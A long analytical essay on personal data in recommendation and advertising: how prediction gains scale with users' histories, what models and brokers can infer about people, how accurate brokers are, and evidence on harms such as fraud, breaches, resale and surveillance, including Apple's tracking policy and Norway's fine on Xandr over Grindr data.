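Small improvements in prediction can be worth a lot of money. Xiong and colleagues consider a 0.02% reduction in their error measure enough to affect revenue noticeably. Their full new system reduced that measure by about 0.25% and raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 4.3% on Facebook's main feed and short videos. They value this at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Longer histories account for only part of the gain, since the system also had a much larger model and a new way of dividing the work. A gain of $500 million would be about 14 cents a year for each of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps daily.

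The mix of actions in a history matters as well as its length. Among histories of 1,000 actions, those split equally between ad views and conversions gave the best predictions. People convert so rarely that a list of 1,000 conversions includes old purchases that may be a poor guide to what they want now. A list of 1,000 ad views is more recent, but each view is less informative.

A deeper model can also make up for a shorter history of each person's actions. A model with six layers and 460 actions per person improved Meta's final ad ranking as much as one with three layers and 1,000 actions, using about the same amount of computation. This counts against the claim that a company needs the longest history it can get. A company could use the result to shorten its records, though Meta's engineers present it as a choice about how to allocate computing power.

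LinkedIn already discards some data, keeping only a random tenth of the posts that members saw without clicking. The new model also uses about 80% fewer input features than the old one, because the raw history made many hand-built summaries of members' behaviour redundant. In live tests, the new system increased the time members spent by 2.10% compared with the old one, with increases of 2.38% among daily users and 0.82% among monthly users. New members, who have little history to learn from, showed no significant change.

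### The same curve seen from both ends

The minimisation studies suggest that a recommender can do without much of a person's history, while Meta and LinkedIn keep finding that longer histories help. A logarithm allows both. Suppose a recommender's score depends on the number of records it has about a person, *n*, like this:

score = 70 + 5 log₁₀ n

The numbers are invented, but the shape resembles what the companies report.

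| Records per person | Score | Gain over the row above | Gain per added record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | | |
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 5 | 0.0056 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 5 | 0.00056 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 records adds 5 points, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. But the second step takes 9,000 new records instead of 900, so each new record adds a tenth as much on average.

Suppose a researcher removes half of someone's 1,000 records and the score drops from 85 to 83.5, which is still 98% of the original. Leysen and colleagues found a similar result for EASE on Netflix film ratings. Keeping the score at exactly 85 would require all 1,000 records. An engineer who extends the same history to 10,000 records raises the score from 85 to 90 and correctly reports that more data still helps, even though removing half of the original records had little effect.

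A company may keep collecting data even when the gain per user is tiny, because small gains add up across many users. If each point of the score earned the company $0.20 per user per year, a tenfold increase in records would earn $1. One more record would then add about $0.00043 a year for a user with 1,000 records, and about $0.000043 for a user with 10,000. Across a billion users with 10,000 records each, adding one more record per user would still earn about $43,000 a year.

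The company maximizes profit by collecting records until the next one earns no more than it costs to store and process. If that cost is $0.00001 per record per year, the company stops at about 43,000 records per person. If the cost falls to a tenth of that, it stops at about 430,000. Falling costs can therefore keep further collection profitable even as the gain from each additional record shrinks.

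This calculation leaves out any cost to the user. If each record also cost the user an expected $0.00009 a year, through theft for instance, the best number of records for company and user together would be about 4,300, a tenth of what the company would choose alone. The harm may also grow faster than the number of records. In the simplest version of the model by Fainmesser and colleagues, doubling the stored data quadruples the harm if users don't change their behaviour. In the example here, doubling the data earns the company only $0.30 more per user.

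The reported comparisons stop at 1,600 actions for Meta and 1,024 posts for LinkedIn, so the row for 10,000 records is an extrapolation. Beyond that range, the gains could well grow more slowly than logarithmically, because longer histories contain older records and people's tastes change.

### One person's data and everyone else's

Recommenders use personal data for training and for prediction. During training, a model learns patterns from many people's records, for example that people who buy running shoes often buy sports socks soon afterwards. During prediction, it applies those patterns to one person's record. Biega and colleagues cut only the data used for prediction, as did Leysen and colleagues. Their models had already learned from other people's full records.

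One person can therefore withhold much of their record and still get good recommendations, partly because others haven't withheld theirs. Biega and colleagues cite earlier research in which a recommender worked well with only the last one to seven days of a user's ratings, especially when few users limited their data. If everybody limited their data, the model would have less to learn from. The minimisation studies give much stronger support for using shorter records in prediction than for using smaller training sets.

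The Meta experiment comes closer to testing a loss of training data. The system lost data on the purchases it normally learns to predict, but kept most of its information about each viewer. Clicks are much more common than purchases, yet ads aimed at likely clickers brought in fewer customers. For an advertiser that wants sales, a few purchase records may be more useful than many clicks, so the kind of data can matter more than the amount.

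Some useful signals come from outside the viewer's own history. At LinkedIn, adding data on a post's popularity with other members improved accuracy by 2.5%. For members with fewer than ten recorded actions, adding a summary of the profile they had written improved it by more than 2%. A recommender can therefore serve someone it has barely observed, but it still uses data about other people or data the person chose to enter.

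### Who gets the gains?

Nearly all of these results measure success from the company's side, in sales, clicks, time spent or the cost of finding a customer. Users may share in the gains, but the figures don't show how much. LinkedIn's members may have spent 2.10% more time because the feed was more useful, or because it was harder to stop scrolling.

Wernerfelt and colleagues offer some evidence that users benefit. Six months after their experiment, ads aimed with purchase data had produced more long-term customers per dollar than ads aimed at likely clickers. People who keep buying presumably like the product. But the researchers acknowledge that the result could also be explained by advertisers continuing to show these customers more ads. They didn't measure how much users value their privacy or what they gain from more relevant ads.

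Even the gains to business may partly cancel out. If better targeting brings a shoe shop a customer who would otherwise have bought from a competitor, the competitor loses that sale. An experiment that changes one advertiser's campaign at a time measures that advertiser's gain but not its competitors' losses.

When Alibaba's home page stopped using personal data, it happened to show some customers 300% more groceries and furniture, and they then searched for 20% more products in those categories. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as recommendations creating new demand, not just helping people find what they already want. The sales that Alibaba lost may therefore have included both products that customers would have been glad to find and products they would never have missed.

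## What can be inferred about people who disclosed little or nothing?

Patterns a recommender learns from other people can expose facts that a person never disclosed. If past customers who bought certain products often bought nappies a few months later, a shop can estimate the chance that a new customer who buys those products is pregnant.

Such inferences are hard to classify as either collection or use. The shop uses the customer's purchases to calculate the estimate, but storing the result gives it personal data about her that it didn't have before. A limit on what companies gather from customers wouldn't cover the estimate, because the shop produced it itself. PCAST's narrow definition of use wouldn't cover it either until someone acted on the estimate.

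### Likes, places and ads

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted traits from the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. Their model correctly distinguished a gay man from a straight man in 88% of pairs, and a Democrat from a Republican in 85%. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears.

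A model that is right about 88% of pairs can still be wrong about most of the men it labels as gay. Such a model might recognise about 80% of gay men while mislabelling about 20% of straight men. In a group of 1,000 men, 50 of them gay, it would label 40 gay men and 190 straight men as gay, so only about 17% of the men on its list would be gay. An advertiser might still pay for the list, because gay men are more than three times as common on it as in the whole group. The list could also reveal the sexuality of any of the 40 gay men who had kept it secret.

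Inferences from location data often require less guesswork. In The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, the ad fraud researcher Augustine Fou says location data is accurate, unlike other commercial data. He cites the outing of a Catholic priest and the exposure of women who had visited reproductive health clinics, but gives no error rate.

Even the ads a person sees can reveal their traits. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave a language model 435,000 Facebook ads that 891 Australian volunteers had seen, and asked it to guess the viewers' traits. The columns show how often the model was right when given one session of 3 to 50 ads, and when given a person's whole history, which averaged about 490 ads.

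| Trait (number of options) | One session | Whole history | Random guesses in census proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 59% | 75% | 50% |
| Age bracket (7) | 20% | 41% | 15% |
| Preferred party (5) | 35% | 40% | 20% |
| Income bracket (12) | 10% | 9% | 8% |

A longer history helped a lot with age and gender, a little with party, and not at all with income. The census is an easy baseline to beat because the volunteers didn't resemble the population. Always guessing the sex more common in the census was right for only 36% of them, so always guessing the other sex would have been right for 64%. Guesses based on the ads were right for 75%.

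In 2022, Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by health causes, religion or political beliefs. But its software still shows different ads to different kinds of people, so anyone who can see a person's ads can infer some things about that person. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could do this without access to Meta's data.

### How often are brokers wrong?

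Advertisers can also buy ready-made inferences. The Markup's *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023) describes 650,000 audience segments offered through the ad platform Xandr. One man told the reporters that his segment misstated his income.

Data brokers often misidentify people's age and gender. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) compared brokers' profiles with what members of a survey panel said about themselves. When 14 brokers identified people as male, they were right 42.3% of the time on average, worse than tossing a coin. When they identified people as men aged 25 to 54, they were right 24.4% of the time, compared with 26.5% for picking internet users at random. Shared devices explain some of the errors. Accuracy on gender was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2%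 in households with them.

Brokers did better on interests. Of the people in "fitness interested" segments, 82.1% were interested in fitness, compared with 48% of the population. For sport the figures were 87.4% and 67%, but that label is easy to get right because Neumann and colleagues counted anyone who played, followed, attended or wanted to read about any sport.

These tests are old, but Neumann told The Record that many brokers' profiles in 2024 were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier. Brokers have little reason to improve them, because each extra category gives a broker another chance to sell. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at an advertising company, has seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor. One broker listed Garcia herself as a Southeast Asian single mother of two, though she is married and has no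 children or Asian ancestry.

Klein reports in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew* that a study by Tucker's team found no correlation between the price of data and its accuracy, so buyers can't use price as a guide to quality. Profiles of wealthy, educated homeowners were more accurate than those of poorer households, which left thinner records. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Brokers Coverage*, found a similar pattern in the broker Experian's data on adults in North Carolina. Younger people, ethnic minorities and residents of poorer areas were less likely to appear, and more likely to have errors in their records if they did.

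A small record doesn't necessarily protect someone from profiling, because a company may fill the gaps with guesses, and a wrong guess can still affect an insurance quote. The brokers' errors are weak evidence about the accuracy of profiles at Meta or Google, which observe their own users directly and don't have to infer who people are from cookies.

### What ordinary writing gives away

Before large language models, predicting a trait from text usually required a large set of labelled examples and a model trained for that trait. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that a general-purpose model could predict traits without either. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

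The researchers tested how well nine models could infer personal traits from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 did best, getting 85.5% of the traits right. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. After a commercial anonymisation tool removed place names from the comments, accuracy on location fell only to about 55%.

The 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers' own conclusions from reading the profiles. They scored only traits they felt quite certain about, which left 1,066 traits, or about two of a possible eight per person. GPT-4 therefore didn't uncover 85% of everyone's traits.

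Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, checked their results against better evidence, the age and sex that 208 Reddit users had stated in tags next to their usernames. They removed comments that disclosed either one directly. Their system found the right sex for 88.5% of users and the right age, or a range containing it, for 80.8%. The simpler method of Staab and colleagues scored 92.1% across the two traits, although it failed on seven people whose histories were too long to process at once. Both methods ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may well do better.

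Khan and colleagues also traced each guess to the posts behind it. The median guess drew on about 3% of a person's posts, or roughly 13 in an average history of 450. Those posts alone were enough for a correct answer 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. So a few posts contain much of the information, but a longer history is more likely to include them.

Models can also infer personal traits from chatbot messages in which people don't describe themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves and had an open model guess personal traits from the remaining messages. The model's F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong labels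 and missed cases, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Language may explain part of the result for country, since few people outside Brazil write to ChatGPT in Brazilian Portuguese.

Most of the information about gender and country was already in the first 5% of a history, so keeping only a short history would do little to hide them. Many of the model's guesses relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as male and fluent English as American. It mistook half the women for men and didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

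Health is harder to study, because researchers would need real patients' conversations along with their records. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used simulated conversations instead. A language model played 240 people from a US health survey, with instructions to keep personal details private, and talked to a chatbot about feeling low. From the conversations alone, another model could recover 33% to 41% of a 21-trait profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health trait, and longer conversations didn't expose noticeably more. A model given a list of facts about the person it is playing may reveal them more readily than a real person would, so these figures are weaker evidence than the tests on real histories.

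Identifying someone probably takes more text than guessing their sex. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people, and warns that each detail a user posts makes this more likely.

### Why people sell their data too cheaply

People who post nothing can still lose privacy through others who resemble them. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this in a market for data. The model works with only two people, such as two sisters.

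A platform wants to predict a trait of each sister, such as how much she would pay for a holiday. The traits each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is *r*. If a sister shares her data, the platform sees her trait plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. The platform's average squared error in predicting a sister's trait starts at 1, and the information revealed about her is the reduction in that error.

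Suppose only Beth shares. Her signal has a variance of 2 (trait plus noise) and a covariance of *r* with Anna's trait. The best prediction removes the covariance squared divided by the signal's variance:

revealed about Anna by Beth's data = r² / 2

That leaves an uncertainty of u = 1 − r²/2. If Anna shares as well, her own signal removes a further u² / (u + 1). Adding the two gives:

revealed about Anna if both share = 2 / (4 − r²)

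| | r = 0 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Beth shares | 0 | 0.41 |
| Both share | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Added by Anna's own sharing | 0.50 | 0.22 |

When the traits of two sisters, Anna and Beth, are closely correlated, Beth's data reveal most of what the platform could learn about Anna. Anna's refusal to share her own data would protect only the remaining 0.22, so the platform needs to compensate her only for that, with money or a free service.

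Suppose each unit of information is worth 1 to the platform, and losing it harms each sister by 2. If the sisters' data were uncorrelated, Anna would demand 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 for data worth 0.50 to the platform. No sale would take place, which is the right outcome because the harm exceeds the benefit. With a correlation of 0.9, and Beth selling, Anna accepts 2 × 0.22 = 0.44. Beth reasons the same way. The platform pays each sister 0.44, learns 0.63 about each, and makes a profit. Each sister loses 1.25 and receives 0.44, leaving her 0.81 worse off than if neither had sold. The platform also gets both sisters' data for 0.89, less than the 1.00 that one would have charged if the other had refused.

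The low price therefore doesn't show that the sisters care little about privacy. This weakens the argument that people's continued use of free services shows they accept giving up their data in return.

The result depends on expectations. If each sister expected the other to refuse, both would turn down an offer of 0.44. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can bring about whichever outcome it prefers. But a single person who doesn't much mind losing privacy can start the selling. If Beth values a unit of her information at only 0.5, she sells regardless of what Anna does, and Anna loses 0.41 units of information even if she refuses every offer.

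Individual consent can't fix this, because Beth's consent covers only her own data and nobody asks Anna. Giving Anna a veto over Beth's data wouldn't work either, since Beth's data also reveal something about many strangers, who would each need a veto too.

Few pairs of people are as alike as a correlation of 0.9 implies, but weak correlations add up. If every pair in a group has a correlation of 0.3, the same method shows that one other person's data reveal 4.5% of the variance in Anna's trait, ten people's data reveal 19%, and a hundred people's reveal 28%. The total can never exceed 30%, however many people are included. In this model, then, a company learns much more about Anna from the first people it covers than from those it adds later, who eventually reveal almost nothing new about her.

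Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A tax set separately for each person would solve it, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider that impractical. They propose a trusted intermediary that would transform each person's data to remove what it reveals about others. The model can't show whether collection or use causes the harm, because it assumes that accurate prediction harms people, whatever the platform does with the prediction.

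### Data as relations between people

Viljoen's *Democratic Data* builds a legal theory on the same dependence. She argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn about populations, and then apply what they learn to anyone with the relevant features. Data therefore create "horizontal" relations between people, as well as a "vertical" relation between each person and the company.

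Suppose 10,000 runners share their watch data with an insurer in return for a discount. The insurer finds that people who stop exercising in winter make more claims, and raises the price for a man who never shared any watch data but whose gym visits show the same pattern. The runners consented, but he has no say over what they share.

Viljoen concludes that rights to withdraw, to receive payment or to sue can't deal with such effects, because each belongs to one person and concerns that person's data. In her view, collecting data is wrong when it creates or deepens unequal relations between groups, even if it respects each individual's choices. She wants public, democratic institutions to decide what data a company may produce and for what purposes. These institutions could also approve collection that benefits the public.

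Her diagnosis is more convincing than her remedy. The runners' example shows why capping the data held about each person may not help, because the insurer needs long records from some volunteers and only a few facts about everyone else. But a democratic institution can also sacrifice a minority's interests, as Congress did with the census in 1942.

### When does an inference count as sensitive data?

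The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives special protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Companies may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A company's business interest isn't one of the exceptions.

In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing data from which people can deduce a sensitive trait counts as processing sensitive data. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of partners. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce a man's sexual orientation from his partner's name.

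Behavioural profiles contain many such clues. A record of visits to a gay dating site or a cancer charity may need the same protection as a statement about the person's sexuality or health, even if the company never adds a label. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the company set out to obtain the information and whether or not it is correct, so a broker can't avoid the prohibition by arguing that its guesses are often wrong.

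It is difficult to decide how strongly data must suggest a sensitive trait before the data itself counts as sensitive. A partner's name makes the inference nearly certain, while a liking for Britney Spears changes the odds only slightly. If any statistical link were enough, almost every long browsing history would be sensitive, which is why Solove would drop categories of sensitive data. If data counted as sensitive only after a company drew the inference, the company could freely store revealing records until then. The categories also omit income, so a company may label someone as short of money without triggering the special protection.

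## What harm follows from holding data, whatever the holder does with them?

A company that uses its records only to choose ads can still expose the people in them to serious harm, because others can get hold of the data. Thieves can steal the records, business partners can keep copies, governments and stalkers can buy them, courts can order the company to hand them over, and a new owner can put them to new uses. Brookman and Hans described several of these dangers but did not measure them. Economists have since tried to measure one resulting harm, fraud.

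### What Apple changed in 2021

Apps could once read an iPhone's advertising identifier by default. A weather app, a game and a loan app from unrelated companies all read the same code, so an advertising company or data broker could merge their records into one profile.

On 26 April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires an app to ask permission before it reads the device's advertising identifier and bars it from asking again after a refusal. Bian, Pagel and colleagues report in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023, revised August 2025) that only 17% of iPhone users had agreed by March 2022.

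Under Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy, apps can still record what people do inside them. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) quotes Apple's exceptions, which let an app share data without asking the user when a broker uses the data solely to prevent fraud, or when a credit reporting agency uses it to judge creditworthiness. It also found that the analytics company Umeng gave several apps its own shared identifier, which could serve the same purpose as Apple's. The policy therefore mainly reduced the number of companies that could build a combined record of someone's activity, and it didn't delete the data they already held.

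### Comparing American postcodes

The policy covered iPhones but not Android phones. If it reduced fraud, complaints should have fallen most where iPhones are most common. Bian and colleagues estimated each postcode's share of iPhones from the phones that visited its shops and banks, using data from the location company SafeGraph. The average share was 46%, and half of all postcodes had between 39% and 52%.

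They then counted complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, from January 2019 to June 2022. Their main model compares postcodes in the same county and month:

expected complaints = exp(a + b + β × iPhone share × after)

Here *a* is a constant for the postcode, *b* is a constant for its county in that month, and "after" is 0 until April 2021 and 1 from May. The constant *a* accounts for differences between postcodes that never change, such as a consistently high rate of complaints, and *b* accounts for events that affect the whole county. The estimate of β is −0.621, so a postcode with an iPhone share ten percentage points higher has exp(−0.0621) = 0.94 times the complaints it would otherwise have had, or about 6% fewer.

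Bian and colleagues report that complaints fall by 6.1% for a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of people who use iPhones, which is close to ten percentage points. Because 83% of iPhone users refused tracking, they calculate that complaints fall by 7.3% for every ten percentage points of the population that opt out of tracking.

The average postcode had about 5 complaints a month per 100,000 residents, so a 6.1% fall is small in absolute terms, about four fewer a year. Total complaints kept rising, and the estimate describes how much less they rose where iPhones were common.

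The size of the effect has also changed between versions of the paper, so its direction is more certain than its exact size. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where one of the researchers works, reported a fall of 3.21% based on an earlier version.

### Where complaints fell

If less tracking reduces fraud, only complaints that involve stolen or misused personal data should fall. Bian and colleagues tested this by grouping complaints by type of financial product, and by whether the person's description contained words such as "theft", "identity" or "data breach". The last column below gives the 95% range for each estimate, calculated from their standard errors.

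| Complaints | Change for a higher iPhone share | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | −5.5% | −8.5% to −2.5% |
| Debt collection | −5.7% | −9.1% to −2.5% |
| Mortgages | −2.8% | −6.7% to +1.3% |
| Student loans | +0.2% | −10.9% to +12.6% |
| Identity theft reports with the words | −7.2% | −9.9% to −4.3% |
| Identity theft reports without them | 0.0% | −2.8% to +2.8% |

Bian and colleagues treat mortgages and student loans as categories that the policy didn't affect. But the range for student loans is wide enough to include a larger fall than the one in credit reporting. The comparison by keyword is much more convincing, because the ranges for reports with and without the keywords don't overlap.

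The fall was smaller in the FTC's broadest database, which also covers fraud that needs no personal data. Complaints there fell by 1.1%, and those involving losses of at least $1,000 by 1.8%. From this, Bian and colleagues estimate how much money the policy saved American consumers:

1.1% × 5 × 83% × $6 billion ≈ $274 million a year

The calculation multiplies by 5 because the estimated effect is for ten percentage points of the market, and iPhone users make up half of it. The $6 billion is the fraud loss reported in 2021. The 1.1% estimate is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate, so the data are compatible with no saving or a saving of more than $500 million.

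In a database of cyber incidents compiled from publicly verifiable sources, the monthly chance of an incident also fell after the policy began, by 4.9 percentage points at financial companies with an app compared with those without one. That is about half the average rate of 9.7%. The fall seems too large to be explained by a prompt about an advertising code, which doesn't make a bank's servers harder to break into. Companies with apps may have differed in other ways, and the incidents include misuse of data as well as break-ins. Complaints also fell more in places where the local banks and internet providers collected more data.

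### The trade in stolen data

Bian and colleagues also compared topics before and after April 2021 in about 124 million posts from 38 forums on the dark web, the part of the internet where criminals trade anonymously. Posts about Apple devices fell by 34% relative to posts about trades such as drugs and weapons. Posts about identity theft, data breaches and similar topics fell by 22%, although that estimate is much less certain. Posts about malware and other tools that don't depend on personal data barely changed.

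Between 2020 and 2023, listings of data that probably came from mobile phones also became about 60% more expensive relative to other listings, as one would expect if the supply had shrunk. But with data from only two dates, three years apart, the researchers can't separate the effect of Apple's policy from that of everything else that happened in between. They call the dark-web evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

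### What else could explain the fall?

iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated than Android owners, and the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently. Relief payments in particular attracted fraud. Bian and colleagues controlled for the payments and found falls of 4.7% to 6.6%. They also pretended that the policy had started in April or December 2020, when the government sent out money, and found no significant effect at either date.

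Differences in income matter more. When they allowed postcodes with different incomes, unemployment and education to follow different paths after April 2021, the estimated fall shrank from 6.1% to 3.4%. It remained statistically significant, but nearly half of the main estimate may reflect who owns iPhones. The estimate also grows to 10% when the data are extended to the end of 2024. The policy's benefits may build up over time, or richer and poorer areas may have been drifting apart for other reasons. The best evidence against the second explanation is that they did not drift apart in the nine quarters before the policy.

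Fraudsters may also have switched to targeting Android users, in which case the comparison overstates the national benefit. The effect was strongest where iPhones were most common, so fraudsters are less likely to have switched to Android users in the same area, but they can target people anywhere in the country.

A change in the opposite direction provides a separate test. In 2016 the US telecoms regulator adopted rules requiring internet providers to get consent before using or sharing sensitive data, such as browsing history. Congress repealed the rules in 2017, before they took full effect. Afterwards, complaints rose more where people were more exposed to providers that collected many kinds of data, by 3.9% to 5.7% for each standard deviation of exposure. This supports the main result but is weaker evidence. The measure of collection comes from privacy labels that Apple introduced in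 December 2020, more than three years after the repeal. When the researchers instead measured collection by the total across each provider's apps, the increase within counties was 2.4% and no longer statistically significant.

Based on all the tests, less data sharing between companies probably reduced fraud, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain. One of the four researchers works at the FTC, which regulates these practices.

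### How advertising data get out

The fraud study can't trace a record from an app to a criminal, but court cases show how some data reached criminals. Bian and colleagues describe Ideal Financial Solutions, which bought Social Security numbers and bank details of people who had applied for payday loans, then took money from their accounts without consent. It needed only two or three facts about each person to do this. The data broker Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million after selling lists of vulnerable people to fraudsters who ran fake sweepstakes and psychic scams. In both cases brokers sold the data deliberately, so a rule against such sales would have applied even if they had been allowed to collect everything.

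A broker's data can be exposed without the broker choosing to release it. In January 2025 a hacker stole location data from Gravy Analytics, an American broker, and posted a sample with tens of millions of location points, the news site 404 Media reported. Gravy's owner told Norwegian regulators that the intruder had used a misappropriated key to its cloud storage. Much of the data seems to have come from advertising auctions in thousands of apps, including games and dating apps, and several of the apps' makers said they had never dealt with Gravy. The break-in exposed millions of people because one company held data on all of them, and it apparently held that data because the auctions had spread it so widely that it reached a company those people had never heard of.

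The length of the data history mattered more in the case of the Catholic priest whose outing Augustine Fou mentioned. In July 2021 *The Pillar*, a Catholic news site, used commercially available location data to link a phone to a senior official of the US bishops' conference, and to show that its owner used the gay dating app Grindr and visited gay bars. He resigned. *The Washington Post* later reported that a Catholic group in Colorado had spent at least $4 million on data from dating apps to identify priests who used them. The records had no name attached, but they covered parts of three years, long enough to show which phone kept returning to his home and office. A single day's data would have been much harder to attribute to him.

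Sometimes a single fact about a person is enough to cause harm. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire bought the workplace address of a woman he was stalking from an online data broker, and killed her there. Keeping shorter histories or including fewer people in the database would not have protected her.

### The Grindr fine

The Norwegian data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft, 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) on 2 October 2026. The Chinese news outlet 界面 reports in *挪威监管机构因隐私泄露对微软罚款近千万美元* (2026) that the fine was the authority's largest so far and that the case involved data on thousands of users in Norway.

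Xandr ran real-time bidding for ad space in Grindr. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, the Norwegian authority proved that Xandr had processed the fact that someone was using Grindr, along with the phone's advertising identifier and IP address. The authority treated the use of Grindr alone as data about sexual orientation.

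Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, describes the Norwegian authority's full decision. It covers July 2018 to April 2020, when Grindr replaced the consent screen that the authority considers invalid. Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for getting consent. The authority replied that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and had to check for itself that the consent was valid. It also found that Xandr had deleted documentation about its processing while knowing it was under investigation.

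The number of companies holding the data mattered most. Each record was tiny, and a dating app has to know who its own users are. The harm, or the risk of it, came from telling other companies who those users were. Grindr had already been fined 65 million kroner, and a Norwegian appeal court upheld the fine, according to *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros* (Kaldestad, 2026). That statement is from the Norwegian Consumer Council, which brought the complaint and warns that such data can lead to discrimination and persecution. The authority didn't need to show that either had happened, because the offence was processing the data without a valid legal basis.

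Microsoft, which bought Xandr in 2022, points out that the conduct came before the purchase. It is reviewing the decision and considering its options, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Vazamento de dados do Grindr rende multa recorde de R$ 48,4 milhões* (2026).

### Governments and new owners

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies can avoid that requirement by buying similar data from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed in a 2021 memo to a senator that it bought such data and said it didn't think it needed a warrant. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel also sold location data to government customers. Data that people gave to a game or a weather app, for advertising at most, can then end up in an investigation.

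Courts can also compel an unwilling company to hand over the data it holds. For years American police served Google with warrants for data on every phone near a crime scene. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that an Arizona man had spent nearly a week in jail on suspicion of murder, partly because Google's records placed his phone near the shooting. The police later arrested someone else, who had sometimes used his car. Google announced in 2023 that it would keep users' location histories on their own phones by default. After that change it has no central copy to search, so it can refuse such requests, which it couldn't have done if it had only limited its own use of the data.

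Companies that hold personal data can also change hands. Xandr was an independent business called AppNexus until AT&T bought it in 2018, and Microsoft owned it by 2022. When the location broker Near Intelligence went bankrupt in December 2023, its stored records were among the assets that creditors could sell. Senator Ron Wyden had found that an anti-abortion group used Near's data to send ads to people who had visited Planned Parenthood clinics, and he asked the FTC to step in. The order approving the sale restricted what the buyer could do with data about sensitive places. The risk in a bankruptcy depends on how long the company keeps data, since it can't sell records it has already deleted.

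### Does being watched change what people do?

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia traffic around June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence agencies were collecting data from large internet companies. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, compared monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related topics over 32 months spanning the news. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, while views of articles on less sensitive subjects did not fall similarly. Interest in terrorism may have been falling anyway, since the Boston Marathon bombing had raised it two months earlier.

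Marthews and Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 other countries around the same date. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and found that searches for the riskier terms fell. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell as well.

Elizabeth Stoycheff ran a randomised experiment with about 250 people. Some read a reminder that the government monitors online activity, and all then saw a Facebook post about US air strikes. Among those who thought most people disagreed with them, the reminder made some less willing to give their opinion, especially those who considered the surveillance justified. The experiment measured only what people said they would do.

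These studies support the claim that awareness of surveillance can change behaviour, but they all concern government surveillance. People may worry less about advertisers than about the police, so the results can't show how much advertising records alone inhibit anyone. The studies also measure the effect of learning about surveillance, not the effect of the amount of data held.

### Most records never hurt anyone

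Defenders of large-scale collection can point out that nearly all stored records do no damage. If Apple's policy stopped the tracking of 100 million Americans, a saving of $274 million a year in fraud losses would come to $2.74 per person, and many people might accept that risk in return for free apps. But the average doesn't show how much harm fraud does to the few people who lose thousands. Most losses also go unreported. *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud* (Başaran Şahin, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) cites reported losses of $12.8 billion for 2024 and an estimate of up to $196 billion for the true figure. If this kind of fraud is equally under-reported, the saving could be about $42 per person.

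Holding data can also protect people. A bank that knows a customer's usual phone and location can more easily detect a thief, which is presumably why Apple exempts sharing for fraud prevention. A strict limit on collection could therefore increase some kinds of fraud while reducing others.

The other part of the defence is that security rules could prevent the remaining harm, but most of the cases above involved no intruder. Better control of a single key might have stopped the theft from Gravy. However, Xandr received Grindr's data because the auction was built to send them, the priest's pursuers bought their data, and Near's records were for sale in an orderly bankruptcy. Complaints also seem to have fallen after Apple introduced its policy, which didn't require any company to improve its security.

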